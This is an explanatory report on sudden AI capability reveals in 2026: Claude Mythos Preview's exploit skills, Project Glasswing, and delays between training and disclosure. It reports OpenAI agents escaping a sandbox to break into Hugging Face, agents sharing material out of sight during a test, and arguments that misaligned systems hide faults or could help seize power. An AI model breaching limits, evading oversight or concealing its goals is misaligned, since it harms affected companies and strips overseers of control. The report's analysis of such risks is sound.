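# How Governments, AI Developers and the Public Respond to a Suddenly Revealed AI Capability

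## What is a sudden reveal of an AI capability, and what would containing it mean?

A sudden reveal is the moment when people outside an AI developer abruptly learn of a large new AI capability. The developer is the company or state body that trains a model and decides who may use it. A few developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, build frontier models, which are the most capable general-purpose AI models of their day. Each new frontier model exists inside the company for a while before outsiders hear about it. Governments, banks, software firms and rival states then find out at roughly the same time and have to decide how to respond.

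Until 2026, sudden reveals of AI capabilities happened mostly in thought experiments and role-played crises. Several real ones happened that year, and each raised the question of containment, which meant something different in each case. Anthropic held back a model, Claude Mythos Preview, because of its skill at breaking into software. The US government forced two later Anthropic models offline. AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers.

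As of December 2026, a frontier model can run a large project for days. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 coordinated more than 1,000 subordinate agents for eight days to build, from scratch, an operating system that boots on a laptop, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic's new Claude Fable and Mythos models deliver momentum ahead of IPO*. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra uses ordinary software and websites much as an office worker would, filling in forms, updating customer records, and installing and testing programs.

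### How the news gets out

A capability can be revealed by a planned announcement, a leak, a visible incident, or outsiders discovering it. Mythos Preview was revealed first by a leak and then by an announcement. On 26 March 2026, Fortune (2026) reported the model's existence after reading a draft blog post that Anthropic had left in an unsecured, searchable data store. Anthropic confirmed that early customers were trying the model and called it a step change. Outsiders learn from a leak like this that a model exists, but they have little beyond the developer's description to judge it by. A planned announcement lets the developer pick the date and brief officials beforehand. Anthropic announced the model on 7 April, and the British government's testers then published their own results in UK AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, which described a step up in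 a field that was already improving fast.

A system's own actions can also expose it. On 16 July 2026 Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets, disclosed an intrusion into its production systems (Bailey, 2026, *An OpenAI Model Escaped Its Sandbox and Broke Into Another Company*). OpenAI models under test had carried it out. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), the model mainly responsible was a highly capable research model that the company had kept for internal use only. Nobody had planned to tell the public about that model in July.

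Discovery by outsiders is the hardest route to document, because the discoverer may keep quiet too. A rival's intelligence service could steal the information, or a government tester could find that a model does more than its maker had reported. The standard precedent is the Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bomb. *Training AGI in Secret would be Unsafe and Unethical*, from the AI Futures Project, points out that it stayed hidden from the US Congress but not from the Soviet Union. A milder case occurred in 2026, when the British institute had already tested Mythos Preview and then received a newer checkpoint, a version saved later in development. The checkpoint completed a simulated network attack called "Cooling Tower", which no model had finished before, in 3 of 10 attempts, according to UK AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*. Anthropic had supplied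 the checkpoint, so the institute was not exposing a secret, but the capability had increased sharply without a new product name or a launch.

Four public bodies do much of the official watching and deciding:

- The US Commerce Department administers most American export controls, the rules that require a licence before a technology goes to foreign countries or foreign nationals, and it formally took the decision to block the two Anthropic models, as Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* reports.
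- The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which sits inside Commerce's standards agency, NIST, tests frontier models before release under agreements with developers, the latest of them listed in NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*.
- The National Security Agency (NSA) is the American signals-intelligence service, and it also protects the government's most sensitive networks.
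- The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), launched in November 2023 under a slightly different name, tests frontier models for the British government and publishes many of its results.

### What there is to contain

A modern AI model is a neural network, a web of simple processing units joined by connections of varying strength. During training, software adjusts those strengths whenever the model makes a mistake, over an enormous number of examples. The final strengths are called the model's weights, and they are stored as a very large file of numbers. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey by more than 100 experts, estimates that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Copying the file costs almost nothing by comparison, and anyone with a copy and enough computers can run the model.

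Whether a capability can be contained depends largely on where the model's weights are. The weights of a hosted model stay on computers that the developer or its cloud partners control, and users send requests over the internet. The developer can monitor those requests, block a customer or withdraw the model. If the model is open-weight, anyone can download the weights, and the developer cannot recall them. Users can also strip out the safeguards more easily and run the model where nobody is monitoring it.

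An AI agent is a model connected to tools, such as a web browser, a command line or a memory store, so that it can carry out multi-step tasks with little human oversight. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) includes in its definition the ability to delegate work to other agents. Containing an agent differs from containing a chatbot, which does nothing until it receives a message. An agent in the middle of a task carries on until it finishes or somebody stops it. Switching off the model also doesn't undo what the agent has already done, such as uploading files, taking passwords or sending messages.

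Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025), in *AI Behind Closed Doors*, define internal deployment as making a system available "exclusively for the developing organization". They expect the most advanced systems to appear inside the companies first, mainly because their most valuable use is speeding up AI research, and they think some may never be released. Outsiders know very little about internally deployed models. *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026) argues that internal use comes before everything the public later receives, so a company's choices at that stage shape which products exist and when. An order to take a product off the market would not necessarily affect the copy that the company's own engineers use.

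### Three things "containment" can mean

Access containment means stopping people from using a particular model. Diffusion containment means stopping or delaying others from obtaining the same capability, whether by theft, copying or their own research. System containment means stopping a running AI system that is acting against its operators' wishes. Different people are responsible for each of these tasks, and success at one does not guarantee success at the others.

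Suppose a hosted model, Heron, finds and exploits software flaws far better than anything else available. Within a day of the news breaking, the developer cuts off every customer, so access containment has worked. But over the previous month, a competitor collected Heron's answers and trained its own model on them, a technique called distillation. Some researchers have brought a model to a high level this way with as few as 1,000 examples, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. A Heron agent has also escaped its test environment and is still running inside the developer's own data centre. Cutting off customers does not affect the competitor's model or stop the agent.

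In a different version of the story, the developer guards Heron's weights and training methods well, attempts at distillation fail, and no rival is within a year of matching it, so diffusion containment holds. But the company keeps the service open because it needs the revenue, a criminal group uses it every day through stolen accounts, and the stray agent is still loose. In another version, engineers notice the agent within ten minutes, shut it down and confirm that it left no copy elsewhere. System containment has then worked about as well as anyone could hope, but the next morning the criminals still have access to the service, and a disgruntled employee steals the weights by copying them to a drive.

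If Heron had been open-weight, trying to contain access or diffusion would have been hopeless from the first downloads, and the developer could have stopped only the copies on its own machines.

The real event closest to the first Heron story is the government-ordered withdrawal of Claude Fable 5 three days after its release, which thezvi describes in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*. This was access containment, and it did not stop other developers from training their own models.

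It is probably more realistic to try to delay the spread of a capability than to prevent it, because a rival can develop the same capability through its own research without a copy of the original model. A November 2025 update to the *International AI Safety Report* (2025) put open-weight models less than a year behind the leading closed ones. The Capabilities Index from the research group Epoch AI, which combines many benchmarks into a single scale, gives a similar picture for 2026. The Chinese developer DeepSeek released its V4 models openly that April, according to R&D World, and the strongest of them scored 149.2. OpenAI's GPT-5 had scored 150.0 the previous August. That is a lag of a little over eight months in general ability, though the lag in a particular skill could be longer or shorter.

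AI systems vary in how hard they are to contain. *Degrees, Dynamics, and Preparedness* (Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues, 2025) plots a dozen scenarios from the literature by how much harm each would do and how hard that harm would be to interrupt. From these it derives three grades: "deviation", which people can contain fairly easily; "bounded" loss of control, which they can contain with difficulty and perhaps at great cost; and "strict" loss of control, which is permanent and ends in human extinction. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) uses "loss of control" more narrowly, for cases where regaining control is extremely costly or impossible, which would exclude any agent that engineers can shut down within a few hours. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* judged that current systems lacked the capabilities for loss of control, but it drew on evidence from before December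 2025 and so does not cover the break-ins of the following summer.

### Why suddenness matters

Nobody prepares for a capability they have not heard of. Until they learn of it, a bank has no reason to hurry to replace its old software, an official has no reason to look up which legal powers apply, and a rival state has no reason to change its budget. They therefore lose any preparation time between the day the system first works and the day they learn of it.

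Suppose Heron first works in January, the public hears of it in June, and an open-weight equivalent appears the following February. Defenders get eight months to fix their software before anyone can run such a model unsupervised. Had they heard in January they would have had thirteen. (This assumes that early news would not have made the rivals hurry, which is disputable.)

The time between a frontier capability first existing and its public announcement is uncertain. AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, guessed three to nine months. There is firmer evidence from incidents, but it measures how long bad news takes to become public rather than how long a model stays secret. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (2026) lists when incidents happened and when they were disclosed. An OpenAI agent's incident at an Australian statistics portal happened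 in June 2026 and became public in September. A case of agents sharing material through a file-hosting service during an internal test in April also became public in September. A failure during UK AISI's own cyber testing was disclosed after about a month. Not all the dates are settled. The same table puts the Hugging Face break-in in May, while OpenAI puts it in July.

Lost months matter more as releases become more frequent. R&D World cites one tracker's estimate that the median gap between a leading lab's frontier releases fell from about 170 days in 2023 to 49 days in the first part of 2026. An agency that needs three months to produce guidance on one model may publish it after the next model is out. To give the government more time, a presidential order of June 2026 asked developers to voluntarily grant it access up to 30 days before a model goes to other trusted partners.

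Learning of a capability late also worsens what the *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls the "evidence dilemma". Officials may entrench measures that do not work if they act early, or leave people exposed to harm if they wait for proof. With months of warning, they can at least collect some evidence before they act.

### The case that few reveals are surprises

Many people who follow the field closely think all this overstates the drama. They argue that AI progress is fairly steady, so anyone who tracks it knows roughly what is coming. Their best evidence is Epoch AI's index. Since September 2024, when the first "reasoning" models appeared, which work through intermediate steps before answering, the top score has risen in a nearly straight line at 14 points a year. Claude Fable 5, the model that the US government pulled, scored 162.5 on its release in June 2026, when the trend line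 was at 162.0. (Epoch included Fable 5 when fitting the line, so the close match doesn't show that the trend predicted its score.) The newsletter AGI Friday's *The Fabled Fable 5* made the same point at the time, describing the model as impressive and a bit above trend, but not really unexpected.

Some evidence makes even Mythos Preview look less abrupt. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) found that earlier models were already good at finding software flaws, and that a surge in spending may explain part of the jump in reported flaws. When curl's maintainers tried Mythos Preview on their software, which was heavily audited and had already been scanned by other AI tools, it found a single low-severity flaw.

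Gradualists seem to be right about general ability, within limits. Epoch's forecast for mid-November 2026 was a score of 168, with a 90% range from about 164 to 174. A model at the top of that range would be five months ahead of the trend line but still within the forecast, and five months is a long time for someone patching a hospital network. The trend has also changed before. Up to early 2025, the older kind of model had been gaining only 6 points a year, so a careful observer extrapolating in the summer of 2024 would have been badly wrong about 2026.

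The view does worse on particular skills. When Epoch built a separate index for cyber ability, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of trend, with a 90% range of 3 to 13 months, chiefly because it was much better at turning a known flaw into a working attack. GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released about two weeks later, was about three months ahead. On the trend, Mythos-level attack skills would have arrived around November 2026, but they arrived in April. UK AISI, which tracks these skills closely, estimated in November 2025 that the length of cyber task a model could complete was doubling every eight months. By February it had shortened its estimate to 4.7 months, and both new models then beat the revised trend by a wide margin. The institute could not tell whether they were a one-off or the start of a faster trend.

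The curve also omits some models. The record-holders on Epoch's general index in spring 2026 are GPT-5.4 Pro in March, GPT-5.5 Pro in April and Claude Fable 5 in June. The series does not include Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April but kept from general release, or the internal research model that broke into Hugging Face.

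## Would a developer announce such a system or keep it secret?

If 2026 is a guide, a developer would announce a new system within weeks or a few months, but keep quiet for longer about how it worked and how much it was speeding up the company's own research. Daniel Kokotajlo, a forecaster at the AI Futures Project, expects much more secrecy once the systems are powerful enough, and has explained in detail why a fairly open company might become secretive.

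### The argument that secrecy is the default

Kokotajlo's 2025 essay for the AI Futures Project is about artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as an AI system at least as good as the best human experts at every cognitive task. He thinks there is a good chance that somebody trains one before the decade is out. He expects the leaders of an AGI project to keep it secret for longer than the three to nine months that he guesses is typical now. They would also find it easier to do so. Companies are tightening security and splitting staff into silos, and an AGI could do much of the research itself. Fewer people would therefore need to know than knew about Dragonfly and Maven, two projects that Google tried to keep quiet in the 2010s. (Dragonfly was a censored search engine for China, and Maven analysed drone footage for the Pentagon.)

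The developer's leaders would fear a public backlash and that competitors would race harder to catch up. Privately, they might also worry that somebody would shut them down. Meanwhile, they would be using the system to build its successors, so by the time of any announcement they would probably have something considerably stronger.

Kokotajlo still expects company leaders to tell the White House, even if they have bad intentions. If the President knew nothing and an employee spoke out, the White House might get scared and shut down the project. If the company had already told the President and asked him to help keep the technology out of Chinese hands, he would be more likely to see the employee as a traitor. The rest of the government probably couldn't stop the project without his approval. He would lack the expertise to judge the company's safety claims, and he would hesitate to bring in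 many outside experts because any of them could leak.

A few dozen people would then have to work out whether the system was aligned, meaning whether it had the goals its makers intended. Kokotajlo thinks they would most likely get this wrong and trust a system they shouldn't, because a system with certain faults would hide them. If they got it right, the same small group would control something that could help them take over the US government. He adds that leaders who had made reckless decisions along the way might be tempted to keep power simply because they feared prosecution, and might ask their AI how to avoid being prosecuted.

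He used to think that openness was the greater danger because it would set off a race that the least careful competitor would win. He now thinks that rivals will race about as hard as they can whatever anyone announces, and that the Chinese government will find out anyway. He compares this with the Manhattan Project, whose leaders hid it from Congress for fear of losing their funding but failed to hide it from the Soviet Union. On this view, secrecy mainly keeps information from a country's own public and legislators.

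The comparison is limited because the government paid for the whole Manhattan Project, which had no customers to win or shares to sell. The Soviet Union also had spies inside it, whereas American AI companies presumably don't spy on one another nearly as much. So a domestic competitor could still learn from an announcement which line of research works, and the announcement could help it raise money to follow. Kokotajlo's answer, that everyone is already racing as fast as they can, is more convincing about governments than about companies that have to justify each data centre to investors.

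Kokotajlo proposes partial disclosure, though he is less sure of his proposals than of his diagnosis. Companies would keep model weights private, but their chief executives would promise publicly not to train AGI in secret. Under company commitments or government rules, companies would have to publish their best internal test scores once a model passed a set level. At least 10,000 outside researchers would get monitored access to every model still in internal use. Each company would also publish a safety case, a document explaining why it believes it is not endangering the public, and its employees could criticise the document online without asking permission. Kokotajlo thinks all this would put ten to a thousand times more brainpower into the safety case and the search for misalignment.

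### Reasons to tell

A company cannot charge customers for a model they have never heard of, and investors want to see growth. Anthropic was preparing a share listing for November 2026 that could have been the largest ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. Public success also helps with hiring, because good AI researchers can find well-paid work almost anywhere and many want to work at companies known for their results.

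Scientific credit is another motive for announcing a system, and OpenAI has received it without releasing the models involved. In July 2025 the company announced that an internal model had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. In 2026 it announced that an internal general-purpose model had disproved the Erdős unit distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs of points on a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. That October it published mathematics manuscripts by an unreleased model. Such results show outsiders that a strong model exists and roughly how good it is at mathematics, but much less about what it could do to a bank's computers. OpenAI published its account of safety failures in models that work unsupervised for long periods about two months after the Erdős announcement.

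A developer may also want to warn the people its model could hurt. Anthropic's draft announcement of Mythos proposed sharing test results with defenders and giving them early access so they could fix their software before similar models spread. A company can't recruit defenders on that scale without acknowledging the threat.

Some sceptics doubt that a company could hide an "intelligence explosion", a period in which AI systems rapidly build better AI systems. They point out that the data centres are visible from space, hundreds of employees would know, the company would have to keep raising money, and the best models may need practice with real customers.

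Most of these obstacles to secrecy look smaller on inspection. Satellite photos of a data centre don't show whether its chips are serving customers or running research agents. The company could keep earning money from weaker models. A handful of scientists might direct thousands of AI workers, which can't speak to journalists privately because the company can read their every message. An employee who did speak out would also need logs or internal documents to be believed, because "our AI is now improving itself" sounds like the hype people in the industry post every week.

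Two of the sceptics' points are stronger. Kokotajlo concedes that his forecast fails if training an AGI requires learning from millions of customers, since that would be hard to conceal. And if several companies are within months of each other, a competitor's product will soon show the world roughly what the secret system can do. Still, a few months of secrecy would be enough for Kokotajlo's argument if the system were improving itself quickly.

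### How long have developers actually waited?

Mythos Preview has the best-documented timeline. Early signs in training worried Anthropic enough that, for the first time, it ran 24 hours of alignment checks before letting staff use the model widely. It gave them an early version on 24 February 2026, according to the system card, a long document on the model's abilities and risks that Anthropic published with the announcement on 7 April.

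The public first heard of the model through an accidental leak on 26 March, 12 days before the announcement. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic acknowledges testing new AI model representing 'step change' in capabilities*, reported that the company's blogging software made uploaded files public by default, and that close to 3,000 unpublished files were open to anyone who looked. Two security researchers had found the material. The leak hardly exposed a hidden project, since the leaked draft already had headings and a publication date.

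Five days later, Nolan's *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool's source code* (2026) reported a second accident at the same company. A developer that leaks two secrets in a week through carelessness would struggle to hide an AGI. Kokotajlo's forecast assumes that security will improve before AGI is built.

Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) reported that the first general release of a Mythos-class model, Claude Fable 5, came on 9 June. That was 105 days after staff first used Mythos Preview.

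More dates emerged in November, when METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, published its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR had spent about 11 weeks studying internal data and interviewing staff. It described three unreleased models, called Model 2, Model 3 and Model 4. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* gives the months when they finished training. METR also identified a fourth unreleased model, from 2022.

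OpenAI finished the initial training of GPT-4 in August 2022. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said in January 2025 that Claude 3.5 Sonnet had been trained 9 to 12 months earlier. He did not make clear whether he meant the version released in June 2024 or the one released that October.

| Model | Start of the count | End of the count | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | Initial training ended, August 2022 | Public release, March 2023 | About 7 months |
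| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Training, early 2024 | Public release, June or October 2024 | 2 to 9 months |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | Leak, 26 March 2026 | 30 days |
| Claude Mythos Preview | Staff use, 24 February 2026 | Announcement, 7 April 2026 | 42 days |
| Anthropic's Model 2 | Training ended, July 2026 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | 3 to 4 months |
| Anthropic's Model 3 | Training ended, August or September 2026 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | 1 to 3 months |
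| Anthropic's Model 4 | Training ended, September or October 2026 | METR's report, 5 November 2026 | Up to 2 months |

Kokotajlo's guess of three to nine months looks reasonable for the older models and somewhat long for the 2026 ones. The comparison is rough because the rows start from different events. Before 24 February, Mythos Preview could already do at least some of what it later did, so 42 days is a minimum. The table is also biased because it can only include models the public has heard of, and would omit any that a company had kept secret for a year.

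When progress speeds up, a gap measured in months also understates what the public is missing. METR estimated that scores for Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. At that rate, a three-month delay hides nearly six months of progress at the old pace. The acceleration is also hard to see from outside. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi writes that someone looking only at released models could argue that there was one jump at Mythos and no other change in pace, but the internal models rule this out.

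This is the closest case so far to the situation Kokotajlo described, in which a company uses unannounced models to speed up its own research. Anthropic had mentioned it in an August risk report, but METR, which read both the public version and a private one, concluded that the public version understated the acceleration. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was making research faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's commentary *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), Anthropic's central estimate in the private version was just under two, and it considered a higher figure plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the private indicators. If that account is right, the public statement was accurate but would still have led most readers to underestimate the acceleration.

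The AI Futures Project has since argued that announcing a model is not enough. Its *Beware delaying public deployment* (2026) tentatively concludes that Anthropic should have released Mythos soon after training it, because people understand a model better by using it than by reading about it. The group advises against delaying a public release unless the company also slows its development and internal use. It acknowledges that a release can help rivals' research, plausibly the biggest drawback in its view, but guesses that the benefits are larger.

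### Outside evaluators

In 2025 Stix, Pistillo and colleagues at Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, found almost no governance of AI systems used inside the companies that build them. Their paper *AI Behind Closed Doors* warned that a misaligned system could end up doing a company's AI research, and that a company could gain enormous power without anyone outside noticing. Kokotajlo worries about much the same harms. By late 2026, Apollo had an agreement to work inside OpenAI.

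Anthropic went first, announcing in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that a METR team was getting "employee-like access". The company reasoned that it can't publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help criminals or competitors, so it would let outsiders see the material and publish their conclusions. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the access of Anthropic's own risk assessors, but can't see customer data, legally privileged information or the design of the models. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings. It can insist on narrow redactions, and METR can object to those publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what they cover. Other evaluators have more restrictive terms. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, needs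 approval before it publishes anything.

A developer with the power to redact an outside study can withhold much of the evidence. In the November study, which Anthropic and METR had arranged separately and earlier, Anthropic could cut any non-public information. METR could still give its main conclusions about risk, and it disclosed that Anthropic had removed most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish defended the cuts in a statement carried by ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026). He accepted that they made METR's work harder to check, but said that explaining exactly what was driving the speedup would give others a roadmap for going faster.

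He has a point. The details that would let outsiders judge how close a company is to runaway progress are also the ones a competitor would most like to have. This problem had barely come up earlier in the year, when Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. According to the report, the companies redacted nothing important to its conclusions, apart from exceptions it notes. But METR was studying whether AI agents inside the companies might misbehave, which gives away fewer trade secrets than a study of why research is speeding up.

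OpenAI's arrangements, announced on 16 November, are more restrictive. In September, its chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised employee-like access. The company then signed agreements with Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire, each for a particular job. They can see some of the resources that OpenAI's researchers use, including unreleased models, source code and training data, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reported that none of them can read the company's internal Slack messages. Apollo's assessors must also involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an employee whom the company hasn't approved in advance. OpenAI replied that no standards for such assessments exist yet, that assessors can ask to speak to more people,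 and that it expects to deepen the arrangements over time.

Apollo has six people working inside OpenAI for four months, and its terms are the clearest on publication. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (thezvi) describes them. OpenAI may ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unflattering, and Apollo may explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo can publish what an employee says in conversation only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm it, Apollo can report the refusal.

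Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) objects that OpenAI often approves the individual assessors and decides which staff they can meet. (The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI.) Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently fired said the structure makes it easy for the company to hide what it wants to hide. All three had worked closely on METR's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in, and OpenAI reportedly fired them over how they shared information in an outside safety collaboration. Whether or not the firings were justified, they give the remaining staff a reason to be careful about what they tell an assessor.

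Suppose that Heron, the imaginary hacking model, first works at OpenAI in January under these terms. An evaluator might well come across it, and hiding it from all four would take some effort. But the public could still wait months to learn about it. Apollo writes up its findings in two reports rather than as they emerge. METR's scope covers one large training run, which may not be Heron's. Transluce might test Heron and find something alarming, but its agreement does not let it publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally.

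## What does restricting a release achieve, and for how long?

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a model that wrote text, but released only a small version because it feared people would use the full model to mass-produce fake news and spam. It released larger versions in stages and published the full model that November, after finding no strong evidence of misuse.

Anthropic went further in April 2026, when it announced Claude Mythos Preview but did not release it to the public. About 50 organisations got access, which gave them a head start of nine weeks before Anthropic publicly released a model of the same class, and roughly four to seven months before anyone could download a comparable one. Some software companies used the time well on their own products, but the volunteers who maintain much of the internet's shared software could not keep up. Most of the flaws that Anthropic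 found in that software were still unfixed months later.

### What Anthropic withheld

Anthropic worried that Claude Mythos Preview could break into software. A vulnerability is a mistake in a program that an attacker could exploit, and an exploit is a working method of doing so. Earlier models were fairly good at finding vulnerabilities but poor at building exploits. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes how Anthropic's own security researchers measured the change. Claude Opus 4.6, released two months earlier, had turned flaws in the Firefox browser's JavaScript engine into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. When the researchers repeated the experiment with Mythos Preview, it produced 181 working exploits.

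The researchers put a program and its source code on an isolated machine, asked the model to find a security flaw, and left it to form guesses and test them. The model found a flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security, that lets an attacker crash machines remotely and that everyone had missed for 27 years. The search of OpenBSD took a thousand runs, cost less than $20,000 in total, and turned up several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no security training asked the model for an exploit in the evening and had a complete one by morning.

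Anthropic had not specifically trained the model to do any of this. Carlini and colleagues attribute the skill to general improvements in coding, reasoning and working unsupervised. If they are right, a rival could develop the same skill just by improving its own models' programming, which every developer is already trying to do.

Anthropic's main argument for acting quickly was that capabilities like those of Mythos Preview would soon spread. *Project Glasswing* (2026) predicted that they would perhaps reach people with no commitment to using them safely, and that the damage to economies and national security could be severe. Anthropic therefore argued that defenders should get the model first. It did not plan to release Mythos Preview generally, but it eventually wanted to offer models of that class to everyone. It first needed safeguards that could detect and block the most dangerous requests,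 and it intended to test them on a less capable model.

On the day of the announcement, more than 99% of the vulnerabilities the researchers had found were still unpatched, so they could describe only a few. For some of the others, they published a cryptographic hash, a short string of characters computed from a document. The hash doesn't reveal the document, but once the document is published, anyone can recompute the hash and confirm that Anthropic had written the document by April.

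### Who got access, and on what terms

Anthropic called the programme Project Glasswing. Counts of its members vary widely. The announcement named 12 launch partners: Anthropic itself, Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorganChase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, NVIDIA and Palo Alto Networks. Anthropic had also given access to "over 40" other organisations that build or maintain critical software, which makes a little more than 50 in all.

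On 2 June the company added about 150 organisations. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) describes them as additions to "roughly 50" initial partners, so the programme grew to about 200, though some readers took 150 as the new total. The key takeaways in a Cloud Security Alliance summary list the 12 launch partners and the 150 additions but omit the 40 or so others already in the programme. The number of organisations with access in early June may have been lower than 200, because each new one had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before it could use the model.

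Partners could use Mythos Preview for defensive work, such as scanning their own and open-source code and staging attacks on their own systems. They reached it through Anthropic's service or the clouds of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. Neither route gave partners the weights, so Anthropic could still cut a partner off. The company promised up to $100 million in usage credits, after which partners would pay $25 per million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) for input and $125 for output. It gave another $4 million to open-source security organisations. In return, partners would share what they learned with each other as far as they could. Anthropic would publish a report within 90 days.

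### What the defenders found and fixed

Of all Mythos Preview's users, Mozilla has published the most detailed account of its work with the model. Its Firefox 150 browser, released in April, fixed 271 vulnerabilities that Mythos Preview had identified. According to Mozilla's *Behind the Scenes Hardening Firefox with Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), 180 were high severity, meaning that ordinary behaviour such as visiting a web page could trigger them. Another 80 were moderate and 11 were low. Mozilla fixed 423 security bugs across all its April releases, compared with 20 to 30 in a typical month of 2025. More than 100 people contributed code to the effort.

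One high-severity bug is seldom enough to take over the browser. Firefox runs each website in a sandbox, a walled-off process with few privileges, and an attacker usually has to combine several flaws to get out of it. Mozilla treats every such bug as potentially dangerous and fixes them all, normally without building exploits to find out which ones an attacker could use. The logs also showed the model repeatedly trying one type of sandbox escape that Mozilla had already blocked by changing the browser's design, and failing each time.

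Mozilla's preparation makes it hard to credit the whole result to the model. Its engineers had already built a system that ran an AI model on many files at once, tested each suspected bug and discarded the ones it could not reproduce. They had found many bugs by running this system with Opus 4.6, a publicly available model. When Mythos Preview arrived, they used it in the same system. Mozilla credits both better models and better techniques.

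By 22 May, the partners had found more than 10,000 vulnerabilities of high or critical severity in their own software, according to the first update to Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare had found 2,000 bugs, 400 of them of high or critical severity, and considered the false-alarm rate better than that of human testers. Palo Alto Networks' latest release had more than five times its usual number of patches. Anthropic did not give a total for how many of the 10,000 vulnerabilities the partners had fixed, which would be the most useful figure.

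Anthropic's published count of fixes for open-source software, which anyone can use and volunteers often maintain, is far lower than its count of suspected vulnerabilities. The company had scanned more than 1,000 projects and found 23,019 suspected vulnerabilities, 6,202 of which the model rated high or critical. Anthropic estimated that it had reported 530 high or critical flaws to the projects' maintainers, who had patched 75. Across all severity levels, the Cloud Security Alliance gives 1,596 reports to 281 projects and 97 confirmed patches.

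Most of the delay came from manual checking. Anthropic or an outside security firm reproduced each bug, reassessed how serious it was, looked for an existing fix and wrote a report. Then a maintainer had to design a patch, which took two weeks on average for a serious bug. Some maintainers asked Anthropic to slow down. Meanwhile, companies using Claude Opus 4.7, a weaker model on general sale, patched more than 2,100 vulnerabilities in three weeks. Anthropic says they were faster because they were fixing their own code and did not have to go through volunteers.

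The May shortfall was partly due to timing, since the usual 90-day period for fixing a reported flaw had barely started. But the share fixed was still low in late summer. *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In* (Garrity, 2026) reviews Anthropic's public ledger nearly five months after the launch. By then the model had reported finding 26,153 flaws. The ledger listed 2,736 of them and marked 202 as fixed, while Anthropic's dashboard gave 421 as fixed. Garrity, who works for VulnCheck, a company that sells information about vulnerabilities, could not reconcile the two figures. By the higher figure, maintainers had fixed 1.6% of what the model reported finding.

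That percentage slightly understates the programme's progress, because many of the 26,153 findings are minor or will turn out to be wrong, and because the ledger leaves out fixes that partners made to their own products. But while a flaw waits in Anthropic's queue, users of the vulnerable program remain just as exposed as before, and once attackers have a similar model they can find the flaw themselves. The queue also lists unpatched flaws in important software, so it would be very useful to anyone who stole it.

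### How long the restriction lasted

The restriction may have failed on the first day. On 21 April Bloomberg reported that a small group in a private online forum had been using Mythos Preview since 7 April, the day it was announced. SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic investigates unauthorized access to restricted Claude Mythos AI model* (2026) says Bloomberg's source supplied screenshots and a live demonstration as evidence, and that the group had reportedly avoided using the model for cybersecurity. Anthropic said it was investigating. According to Fortune (2026), the group gained access partly because one member worked as a third-party contractor. Nobody reported any harm, but the public did not hear about the access for two weeks, and a criminal group would have had no reason to avoid using the model for hacking.

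OpenAI caught up on one important measure almost as fast, when it released GPT-5.5 later in April. The measure was UK AISI's test "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network that would take a human expert about 20 hours. Mythos Preview was the first model to finish it, in 3 of 10 attempts. UK AISI reported that GPT-5.5 also finished it in 3 of 10. By then, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished it in 6. Anthropic's lead in building exploits was larger, though, and lasted longer.

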